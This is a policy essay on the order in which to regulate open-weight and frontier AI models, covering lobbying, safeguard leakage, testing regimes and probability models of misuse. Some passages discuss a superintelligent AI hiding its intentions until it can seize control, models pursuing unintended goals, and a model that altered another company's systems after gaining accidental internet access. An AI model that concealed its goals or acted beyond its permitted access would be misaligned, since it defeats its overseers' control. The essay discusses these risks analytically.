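In July, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly lobbying on a shared agenda. They wanted the government's reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and were raising alarms about Chinese open-source models. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter against restrictions. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among the subjects it lobbied on.

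Both companies reject the accusation. Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness". When Ball called a world dominated by open models a "dystopian hellscape", OpenAI said he was not speaking for the company. According to Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models*, Ball later said he was not asking the government to discourage Chinese AI.

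The reports and the denials could both be true. Amodei denies seeking a ban on open weights as a category, but he openly supports measures against distillation, tighter controls on chips and mandatory tests. These could make it harder for Chinese companies to build or publish good models. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could restrict even independently developed models. Anthropic has therefore probably lobbied for measures that would hurt its open competitors. It is harder to judge whether it has privately asked for more than it says in public, because the reports rely on anonymous sources.

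Amodei worried about open models for years before they threatened Anthropic's sales, and the other side has commercial motives too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights. The Information found that some competitors wanted the government to focus on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are the most capable. That is a kind of frontier-first policy, and it would benefit those competitors.

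The companies that favour open weights also have plenty of influence. The Trump administration considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open models, and three of its most senior officials spent weeks discussing how far to go. It backed off for the time being after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration had still not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist by mid-October. If OpenAI and Anthropic did ask for a crackdown, Nvidia and Microsoft seem to have been at least as persuasive.

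### Would developers still accept rules?

The last part of the fourth premise is about bargaining. A closed developer that competes with unregulated open models has a reason to support a general law, because the law would bind its competitors too. If the government restricts open models first, the developer already has what it wanted and can spend its money resisting the rest of the law. This argument is plausible, and it is a good reason to restrict open models only in exchange for developers' support for the general law.

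But unrestricted open models can also help developers resist rules. Sacks, for example, argued that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", citing a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 security bugs that closed American models refused to work on. The claim came from a single developer who used the model, but whenever a good open model exists, any closed developer facing a strict law can argue that its customers will move to a Chinese model without the same limits.

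Which effect is stronger probably depends on the rule. A duty to refuse certain requests makes a product worse for some customers, so developers can cite open competition as a reason to oppose it. They have little such excuse to oppose a duty to report accidents or secure internal tests, which doesn't make the product worse. Regulating frontier developers first therefore works best with rules on what happens inside the laboratory, which are also the rules most clearly supported by the Hugging Face incident.

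### "Pacing the Frontier"

Some people who build frontier models have asked for more than safety tests. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's announcement, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

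The letter calls for preparing for a slowdown but not for starting one now. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints its full text, which does not mention open weights. Amodei, Ball and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories, and both companies endorsed the letter. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed it on the day of publication.

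The letter supports the frontier-first position because people unusually well placed to judge the technology see the danger at the frontier itself. Their companies could gain from a slowdown that preserved their lead, but a slowdown would also cost them a great deal, and OpenAI had just shown that it had a real problem. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter too mild because it presents the danger as something better security and oversight could manage.

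A slowdown would be hard to reconcile with leaving open weights unrestricted for long, though. If closed American developers stopped improving their models and open developers carried on at the same speed, the best open models would catch up in about four months, or longer if Anthropic is right that Chinese developers depend on distilling American models. The signatories seem to understand this, since they want to pace progress "frontier-wide" and through an international effort. Governments could begin with the closed developers, but they would have to include developers of the strongest open models before those models caught up.

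### The interim

The most obvious objection to waiting to restrict open models is that nobody can recall weights released in the meantime. How serious this is depends on the length of the wait. If a law on frontier developers takes two years to pass and start working, and open models trail closed ones by six months in hacking, then any hacking ability that closed models gain in the first 18 months will be free to download by the time the law has any effect.

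Supporters of regulating frontier developers first can reply that restricting open models in one country would not stop releases in another. The strongest open models come from China, and an American law would mainly remove the American ones. Supporters can also note that open models have so far caused much less damage than people feared, at least outside the abuse of image generators. But neither reply covers an open model that could help someone start a pandemic. *Thoughts on open source AI* imagines a model that could show anyone how to create a black hole, and its author hopes that even strong supporters of openness would keep it closed. A sensible case for regulating frontier developers first therefore needs an exception for extreme dangers. Scott Alexander also makes such an exception in his argument for waiting until harm is visible.

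Another problem is that restrictions postponed until frontier developers are regulated may never come. Nobody has defined when those developers would count as regulated, and companies that profit from open models have an incentive to keep calling the rules inadequate. The industry letter, for instance, calls restrictions "premature" without saying that a law on frontier developers would change that. Conversely, *Thoughts on open source AI* would allow an open release once society had protected itself against the model's dangers, and a reader raised a similar objection, that nobody would have an incentive to certify that this had happened.

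The answer in both cases is to set the conditions beforehand, so that neither side can keep changing them. Without agreed conditions, regulating frontier developers first is hard to tell apart from opposing restrictions on open weights altogether. Legislators at least have proposals to start from. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner called in July for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models, the latest of several plans for AI legislation that year.

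The third objection is that rules for developers may move power to the state. A government that can block a model for safety reasons can also threaten to block it for political ones, and companies that need its approval will hesitate to refuse its requests. Some people opposed even "Pacing the Frontier" as a step towards international tyranny.

The reply is that the American government already has this power and used it in June without a clear procedure. A good law could narrow the power by setting out what officials must prove and letting companies appeal. The objection also supports regulating frontier developers first, because citizens would still have open models while they learned how the government used its new authority. But that reason would still apply once the law was working. People who value open weights mainly as protection against the state may be least willing to let a government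 restrict open models when it already has effective control over frontier developers.

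## The case for restricting open weights first, or at the same time

The argument for restricting open weights first is that governments should control releases that can't be undone before those that can. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, and other companies keep publishing them while legislators work on a law for frontier developers. A closed model can go on sale today and face new rules next year, or be withdrawn within hours, as Fable 5 was in June. Hardly anyone has set out the argument in full, but its parts appear in interviews, essays and policy proposals.

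### What irreversibility is worth

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 100 models at some level of ability would cause $500 billion of damage if it stayed in circulation. A closed developer notices the problem and withdraws its model after a tenth of the damage is done, while an open developer can't withdraw its model. A government could require two months of tests, which would catch 80% of the dangerous models. Each month of delay costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits.

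| Illustrative case | Expected loss without tests | Loss the tests prevent | Cost of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open model | $5 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Closed model | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |

On these figures, the government should test the open model and let the closed one go on sale without testing it. But the result depends on how quickly the closed developer reacts. If it withdrew the model only after half of the damage had been done, the tests would be just worth their cost for the closed model too. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, so the government can't assume a quick reaction.

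A mistaken delay is also easier to correct than a mistaken release, since a developer that holds back a harmless model can still publish it later. Some companies that publish open-weight models accept this. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), for example, Thinking Machines describes release as irreversible and proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage.

Developers can't always withdraw closed models either. According to the July industry letter, as quoted by Willison, closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If thieves copied a closed model's weights, its developer couldn't recall those copies. Theft would probably spread the model less widely than publication, though it might give the model to a hostile government. Closed models are therefore easier to withdraw than open ones, but this advantage depends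 on developers guarding their weights well, which is a reason to regulate those developers.

### Who defends restrictions

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has opposed open-sourcing big AI models. In 2023 he said it might be better if a few big companies, "preferably in several different countries", developed dangerous AI and learned to control it, according to Tech Monitor's *Open source LLMs could make artificial intelligence more dangerous*. In early 2024 he went further, saying that "the most important regulation should be not to open source big models" because criminals could retrain them, according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*. He compared open release to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops.

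His recent proposal is broader. Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it* reports that he wants an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give it good statistical evidence that the model does more good than harm. The quoted remarks don't distinguish between open and closed models, so they fit restricting both at the same time better than restricting open weights first.

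In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the prize with Hinton, says that open weights speed up safety research, including his own group's, and help to share power. But once models have dangerous capabilities, he says, "it is impossible to prevent bad actors from using them". He also co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues on finding technical ways to manage the risks of open models.

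According to Nageswaran's *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world*, Mustafa Suleyman argued for banning powerful open models in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI business, and Microsoft organised the industry letter against restrictions. Nageswaran opposes a general ban but makes an exception for biology. He argues that a society can respond to most harms after they happen, but that after a man-made pandemic "there is no afterwards worth speaking of". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes restrictions, names Hillary Clinton among those who consider open models riskier than equally powerful closed ones.

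Very few organisations campaign for restrictions. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that most AI safety groups have stayed quietly neutral, and he knows of none that makes the issue central to its work. Some have proposed policies that would rule out powerful open models, but they treat this as a side effect. Clark (2025), for instance, lists limits on powerful open releases among possible measures, alongside better protection against weight theft and close monitoring of AI researchers.

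*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* helps to explain why people who fear open models may not campaign against them. The essay, written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, estimates that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. The estimate is very rough. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, so adding 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a similar pandemic would mean 30,000 expected deaths. The author thinks the increase would be somewhat larger, but reaching 100,000 would take about a third of a percentage point or a deadlier virus.

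The author nevertheless advises people who mainly fear an AI takeover not to campaign against such releases. The author argues that open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control, and that they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Since the author puts the chance of a takeover at about 30%, even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh the deaths. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, governments could restrict the largest releases without losing much of the research benefit.

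The same essay sets a higher threshold, saying that open release will probably be harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. The author doubts that large companies or governments would want to publish such models anyway. That seems less plausible now that Moonshot has published Kimi K3 and Xi Jinping has endorsed open-source AI, both in the same month.

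### How safeguards leak

Suppose that in January a closed model becomes the first able to break into ordinary company networks. A law requires its developer to filter dangerous requests and check customers' identities, so a criminal has to get past these safeguards or find another tool. In July, an open model reaches the same ability. Its publisher may include filters, but the criminal can run a copy without them. The closed developer must still follow the law, but its safeguards now mainly affect law-abiding customers.

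This leakage requires only a few determined users to move to open models, and strict safeguards can push harmless users to move too. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that Fable makes users switch to a weaker model even for simple biology questions. A biology student who often runs into this has a good reason to download an open model instead.

Time is what the law has bought, and the amount is equal to the lag. How much that helps depends on how long defenders need. If they start work when the closed model appears, and its safeguards hold, then:

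months of exposure = months defenders need − lag

If the lag is six months, software companies that need nine months to repair their products would be exposed for three months instead of nine, and a vaccine programme that needs three years would leave people exposed for 30 months instead of 36. Holding back the open model until defenders were ready would eliminate the exposure in both cases, provided nobody else released an equivalent model. The case for restricting open releases is therefore much stronger in biology than in hacking.

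Open-weight models take time to match each new ability in closed models, so rules on closed models would keep providing extra time for as long as that lag lasted. Estimates of the lag vary. The UK AI Security Institute measured four to seven months for hacking. Bengio said in June that competitors could take six to 12 months to match a company that had developed safeguards, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Pioneer Admits* (2026).

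Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, argues that most AI policy assumes governments can intervene in the services of a few companies, for instance by requiring filters or identity checks. Clark, who works at Anthropic, thinks published weights for a model like Kimi K3 "completely change this". *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* similarly criticizes Dario Amodei's earlier proposals because nearly all of them assume that criminals don't have the weights.

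The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, has the same gap. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, or cut off its users, in an emergency. As thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill covers only hosted models, and nobody can build such a switch for a downloaded one. He supports the bill anyway, and he is right to, because an emergency may well begin with a closed model.

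The events of June show how quickly customers can find a substitute. Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI, released GLM-5.2 one day after the order against Anthropic, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Zhipu's founder publicly regretted the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". GLM-5.2 was less capable than Fable 5 at hacking, so the leakage was mostly of customers rather than of the dangerous ability. The order could not have caused the release, since developing a model takes far longer than a day.

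Leakage mainly weakens rules about what customers may do. A law that makes OpenAI isolate its tests properly still works after a Chinese developer releases an open model. Rules that cover only frontier developers can therefore address accidents inside laboratories, but they stop hindering terrorists after a few months unless the law also covers open releases.

### Amodei's proposal of 27 July

Three days after the industry letter, Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company was not calling for a ban on open-weight models as a category. He instead asked the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop large-scale distillation of American models. He also asked governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

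The tests would take place before release and would check for dangers in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks open models may be more dangerous, but he says the size of the risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

This avoids the problem of order by putting neither kind of developer first. It would also reduce leakage, because an open model that reached a dangerous ability six months after a closed one would face the same test. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* interprets the three policies as attempts to regulate what determines how powerful open models can become. That seems accurate for the policies on chips and distillation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic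 CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, critics reply that chip controls mainly help China's own chip industry grow, and that distillation is a legitimate technique.

Amodei described the idea of testing as close to a consensus, and a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives this some support. Clark summarises it as a plan for a standards body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release, and the system could become law once the tests had proved reliable.

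Amodei and Hinton appear to agree, but Amodei would test for dangerous capabilities, while Hinton would make a company prove that its model does more good than harm. If the tests were inconclusive, a model might pass under Amodei's rule and fail under Hinton's. This difference matters most for open weights, because the publisher can't undo the release.

### When a test becomes a ban

Alexander suspects that Amodei's position would implicitly exclude frontier open models. Whether it would depends on what the testers examine. The table compares two models with the same dangerous hacking skills, both trained to refuse harmful requests and equipped with good filters.

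| What the testers examine | Closed model | Open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model as supplied, with its safeguards | Passes | Passes, though users can remove the safeguards |
| The model with its safeguards removed | Fails | Fails |
| The model with only the safeguards that users can't remove | Passes if its filters and monitoring work | Fails |

Testing models with their safeguards in place would do little about criminals, who can remove the safeguards from open models. Testing both open and closed models without safeguards would keep the best closed models off the market too, which the companies calling for tests presumably don't want. A sensible regulator would probably count only lasting safeguards, and would therefore approve the closed model and reject the open one. So Alexander's suspicion seems correct for any model with a clearly dangerous ability, at least with current safeguards.

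Some supporters of safety rules openly say that such rules would restrict open weights. A passage published in Haggstrom (2023) predicts that increasingly strict safeguards would be "a de facto ban on sufficiently capable open source frontier models". thezvi thinks no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. Alexander, who doesn't campaign for restrictions, thinks people who support policies that would damage open weights should admit it.

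Amodei does offer open developers a way to pass. He cites Anthropic's work with AE Studio on GRAM, a method that puts dangerous knowledge in removable modules. But the researchers tested it only on fairly small models, and it may not work for hacking.

The test could also become easier to pass as society became better prepared. Before a release, Thinking Machines asks whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. A regulator doing the same might reject a model with strong hacking skills in January and approve it in October, after software companies had fixed the flaws it could exploit. The rule would then delay the open release of models with strong hacking skills, but it might block those with strong biology skills for many years.

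thezvi expects open models to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos within about a year. If he is right, a regulator created now would soon have to make such a decision about a real model, with thousands of companies waiting to use it.

### Power, burdens and borders

Restricting open weights could also have permanent effects. In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably a more likely outcome than loss of control. He thinks such a dictatorship would be "much harder to get rid of" than fascism or the Soviet Union, because its rulers would have far better tools for surveillance and persuasion. If banning open models made that outcome more likely, the asymmetry between irreversible release and reversible restriction would largely disappear.

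Supporters of restrictions can answer that nobody can recall weights once they are published, whereas legislators can repeal a ban unless it has helped somebody seize power and prevent its repeal. Open weights also give limited protection against a government that controls the army and most of the chips. Both points are good, but a ban could still help somebody seize power. Legislators could reduce that danger by making the ban expire unless they renewed it, though this wouldn't help after a coup.

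Bengio would rather have a coalition of countries develop advanced AI together, so that no single company or government controlled it. In 2023, Hinton preferred having several companies in different countries develop it, for a similar reason. Either arrangement could spread power without giving the weights to criminals. But a coalition would take years to negotiate and could still exclude most of the world, while open models already exist.

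Requiring the same tests of everyone would also burden open developers more than closed ones. An open developer has to find every serious fault before release and test for ways attackers might retrain the model, which takes time and money. Exempting weaker models would protect most small developers. For the rest, the extra burden reflects a real difference in risk, which is a better reason to help them pay for tests than to exempt them.

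*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, a mistake by the testing company gave the model internet access, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, thinks it makes no sense to test the new version less rigorously just because anyone will be able to download it.

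Borders are a bigger obstacle, since the strongest open models come from China. Bengio says in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety* that somebody could build a dangerous model in one country and somebody in another could use it to attack a third. An American law that only stopped American companies from publishing models would do little about this. Nageswaran says that no law can reach the copies that already exist, and Semafor's article calls enforcing a ban "futile".

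Amodei concedes that tests would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to them. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi, in his July speech in favour of open source, also warned about the advance of AI, and it suggests that limits may now be necessary. If Beijing decided that they were, it could stop the release of the strongest open models far more easily than Washington could. People outside China who rely on those models as a hedge would have no say in the decision.

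### Would restrictions reduce the risk or hide it?

MacCarthy wants the US government to include open models in its voluntary reviews of new models, which he says appear to leave out open weights. He considers a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but he would outlaw individual models that failed the reviews. He thinks Congress should eventually make the reviews mandatory, with public accountability.

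One objection is that users can remove an open model's safeguards. He replies that they can do this to closed models too, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is true, but distillation produces a different model, usually a weaker one, and a closed vendor can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job. His proposal would work better if the reviewers tested open models with their safeguards removed, but then more open models would fail.

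On enforcement, MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Some criminals would still find copies, as they find stolen credit cards, but ordinary businesses would avoid them. He would also make passing the review a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give Washington something to bargain with in talks with China.

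However, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights "may reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk". People who lost access to open models might use unapproved copies, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules, and regulators would then know less about what they were doing.

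Restricting open weights would do the most harm in countries that can't build their own models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors needed for AI. For many of the others, a small open model running on ordinary computers may be the only alternative to sending their data abroad.

The evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. American prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. Both cases show that people evade restrictions, but not how much harm restrictions prevent. Regulators also have little visibility to lose over open models run at home, since nobody monitors that use now. They would lose more if customers of large American hosts moved to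 hosts abroad.

MacCarthy and Gomes are probably both right, but about models of different sizes. Kimi K3 is too big for ordinary machines, so most of its users depend on companies that an American court could order to stop hosting it. A small model runs on a home computer, where such an order would not reach it. In 2025, small models were matching the frontier within about a year. If open models trail the frontier by six months in hacking, a ban on hosting the dangerous large ones might delay access to their abilities by roughly another six months, until a small model could do the same things. That estimate assumes that foreign hosts cooperate and that small models catch up as fast in hacking as they did in general ability.

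Gomes would leave weights open and put the controls in the chips. Special hardware could prove which programs it was running and limit large unapproved jobs. These controls would apply to people whom a ban on downloads misses, though not to those with older chips. Whoever approved the jobs might also be able to stop a journalist or an opposition party from running a model they had already downloaded. Gomes recognises the threat to civil liberties and wants an international body, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to run the system. Without such a body, hardware controls could weaken open weights as a hedge against concentrated power more than a ban on a few dangerous releases would.

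## Waiting for visible harm, and what delay costs

Legislators must act on a forecast whether they restrict open weights first, regulate frontier developers first or do both at once. Scott Alexander thinks people who worry about AI should mostly wait. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, he proposes campaigning in advance only against dangers that it would be too late to address after a "foreshock", his term for a first, smaller disaster.

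His reason is political, and he cites 9/11, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that people resist preparing for a disaster but demand a response afterwards. Demanding a ban early uses up a lot of goodwill and probably fails, while the same ban might pass with little effort after an attack.

### Three dangers and one test

AI takeover passes Alexander's test. A superintelligent AI that planned to seize control would hide its intentions until it was ready, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, and would judge its chances more accurately than Japan did. Learning to control such a system could also take years, so people have to start the research before they see any harm.

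Alexander still doesn't consider open weights a priority, because he expects closed models to stay about six months ahead. If developers had closed models under control before open ones caught up, the closed models could help people prepare for dangerous open ones. That is far from certain, since Alexander also says that nobody currently knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

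Hacking fails the test because criminals already hack hundreds of people every day. Alexander expects that if open models helped criminals do billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed.

Alexander thinks bioterrorism probably fails it too. The median attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed nobody, and the usual agents, such as anthrax and ricin, are hard to use on a large scale. AI would make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. Someone might then kill two people with an anthrax letter instead of one, and he predicts that the government would "go into panic mode and ban everything".

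The argument is advice to a movement with limited political capital. It doesn't show that restrictions would be bad policy, and Alexander doubts that powerful open weights can last. A government with a secure majority could accept all his facts and still impose restrictions now. He also admits that it sounds callous to accept billion-dollar hacks or anthrax deaths as a consequence of waiting.

Waiting also means that a frightened government will write the restriction. The June order against Anthropic showed how crude an improvised measure can be. People who value open weights as protection against the state should be especially wary of a ban that officials draft in the week after an attack.

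### The chance of no warning

Alexander raises the strongest objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attempted attack after AI makes attacks slightly more effective but before it makes them catastrophic.

The size of this problem depends on two numbers. Let r be the number of attempts per year that the public would notice and connect with AI, and let T be the number of years between slight and catastrophic help from AI. If attempts arrive independently and at a steady rate, then:

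chance of no warning = e<sup>−rT</sup>

Here e is about 2.718. With one attempt every two years (r = 0.5) and a gap of six months (T = 0.5), the chance of no warning is 78%. With four attempts a year and a gap of one year, it is about 2%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the strength of the argument depends on the rate of attempts and the length of the gap, and Alexander doesn't estimate either.

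A warning must also come early enough to be useful. Terrorists might need months to turn a model's advice into an attack, and a government needs time to respond. Developers would keep publishing better models in the meantime, and a later ban couldn't recall them. If these delays add up to six months, a ban can stop only models due more than six months after the first dangerous ones. The last column below therefore subtracts six months from the gap.

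| Attempts per year (r) | Gap in years (T) | No warning at all | No warning in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 78% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 61% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 22% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 14% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 2% | 14% |

If the gap is only six months, even frequent attempts don't help.

### What could settle the numbers

Historical records give a rough idea of r. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year, and other estimates of biological crime and terrorism that range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 biological terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019, about 0.7 a year. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* gives a broader count of 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020, about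 four a year.

Only some of these attempts would serve as a warning about AI. If there were four a year, attackers used AI in a quarter of them, and investigators discovered this half the time, r would be 0.5.

The chance of a warning would be much lower if governments reacted only to deaths. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. One fatal attack in about 42 years gives an annual rate r of roughly 0.02, which means a 98% chance of no warning even if the gap lasts a year. Alexander finds the low death toll reassuring, but it also makes a foreshock less likely, because an attack that would have killed nobody still kills nobody if AI doubles its effectiveness.

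He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If attempts rose steadily from 0.5 to 2 a year over a six-month gap, the chance of no warning would be 54%, compared with 78% if they stayed at 0.5 a year.

Hacking seems to have become more frequent. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks involving AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. But professional hackers attack people every week and can use AI to work faster, whereas would-be bioterrorists are few and still need a laboratory. Estimating r for biology would require police to record whether suspects had used AI, including in plots they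 stopped.

T is harder to estimate. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months, the gap would last three years. For the gap to last six months, effectiveness would have to double about every three weeks. By this calculation, Alexander's confidence looks reasonable.

The gap could be much shorter if an attack has several steps that must all succeed. An attacker with a 25% chance at each of five steps has about a one in a thousand chance of completing all five. Raising the chance at each step to about 29% roughly doubles the overall chance, while raising it to 100% multiplies the overall chance by 1,024. If the success rate at each step doubled every four months, it would go from 29% to 100% in about seven months.

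Researchers could measure this by repeating the same laboratory trial with each new generation of models and recording how many people complete each step. The 2025 trial with novices is a starting point, but a single trial can't show how fast the success rate is rising.

Alexander's last reply is that hacking alone will get people's attention, even if no bioterrorism incident serves as a warning. Hacking is certainly frequent enough, but his argument works only if governments respond to cyberattacks with restrictions strict enough to prevent biological attacks.

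### Do governments react to the first harm?

A partial test came in the autumn of 2026. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described attacks by a group linked to China. The group ran ARTEX, a program that lets AI models operate hacking tools, mainly with DeepSeek. The Vanguard USA reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike said about 140 were compromised, though it confirmed further activity by the attackers inside only nine.

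Washington's response was measured. In November, the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but it had not restricted the models' developers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two House committee chairmen went further, calling for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure. Even that would be much narrower than a general ban on open weights.

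The reaction in China was stronger. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights. These changes followed an October government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. But CrowdStrike published its findings at the end of that month, so the findings may have had little influence on the proposal.

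The Hugging Face break-in led to a campaign for open models. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, calls the break-in the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long feared. Within days of the news, companies had published their letter against restrictions, and dozens of them had formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. This response was reasonable in some ways, because the models responsible were closed. But it shows that a disaster won't necessarily lead to the policy wanted by those who predicted it.

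Alexander could say that none of these events hurt enough voters to count as a foreshock. DeepSeek also sells access through its own service, so the ARTEX attacks don't clearly show what open weights add. Both points are fair, but they leave his prediction without a clear threshold. If governments act only after hundreds of deaths, useful warnings will be rarer than his anthrax example suggests.

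A government could prepare its response without imposing it yet. *Thoughts on open source AI* recommends rules of the form "if [evidence of danger], then [policy]". People who think the danger is imaginary should find such a rule easier to accept than an immediate ban, because they expect the evidence never to appear. The rule would also let the government respond faster after a warning.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a 2024 thread, makes a similar conditional proposal. It accepts open models that trail closed ones by a year or two, but calls for a compulsory delay before release if they catch up, so that defenders can use the new model first. The average lag is now about four months, so open models have arguably caught up.

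### The value of another year

The following model is original and deliberately simple. Suppose open weights lower the yearly chance that somebody entrenches their power by h, and raise the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse by m. Let H and M be the harm that each outcome would do. Keeping open weights unrestricted for another year is better if:

hH > mM

For example, let h be 0.3 percentage points and m be 0.2. If the two outcomes are equally harmful, open weights should stay unrestricted. If misuse would do twice as much harm as entrenched power, the government should restrict them.

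The case for regulating frontier developers first is that h is high while they are unregulated. Once good rules provide another check on them, h should fall, and restricting open weights becomes easier to justify. The case for restricting open weights first depends on mM already being larger than h.

Waiting also does more damage if m grows as open models improve. Suppose h stays at 0.3 percentage points, m starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, and each harm counts as a loss of 100 units. Open weights then bring a net benefit of 0.2 units in the first year and 0.1 in the second, followed by a net loss of 0.1 in the third and 0.5 in the fourth. Someone who waited four years for visible harm would lose more in the fourth year than they had gained in the first two combined. But h might also grow if more powerful AI made it easier to seize power.

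### Why the order matters

The order of regulation matters largely because a policy's effects outlast the policy. Weights released before a ban remain available after it, and influence that developers gain during a ban remains after later regulation. If these effects ended with the policy, legislators could compare hH with mM every January and change the rules, and a mistake would do harm for only a year.

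Let w be the number of extra years' worth of misuse risk that one year's releases cause after a later ban. Let p be the number of extra years' worth of entrenchment risk that one year of restrictions causes after they end. Another year without restrictions is then better if:

hH(1 + p) > mM(1 + w)

The table uses the first example, in which h is 0.3 percentage points and m is 0.2, and again values each harm at 100 units.

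| Illustrative case | p | w | Entrenchment loss avoided | Misuse loss added | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing persists | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Stay open |
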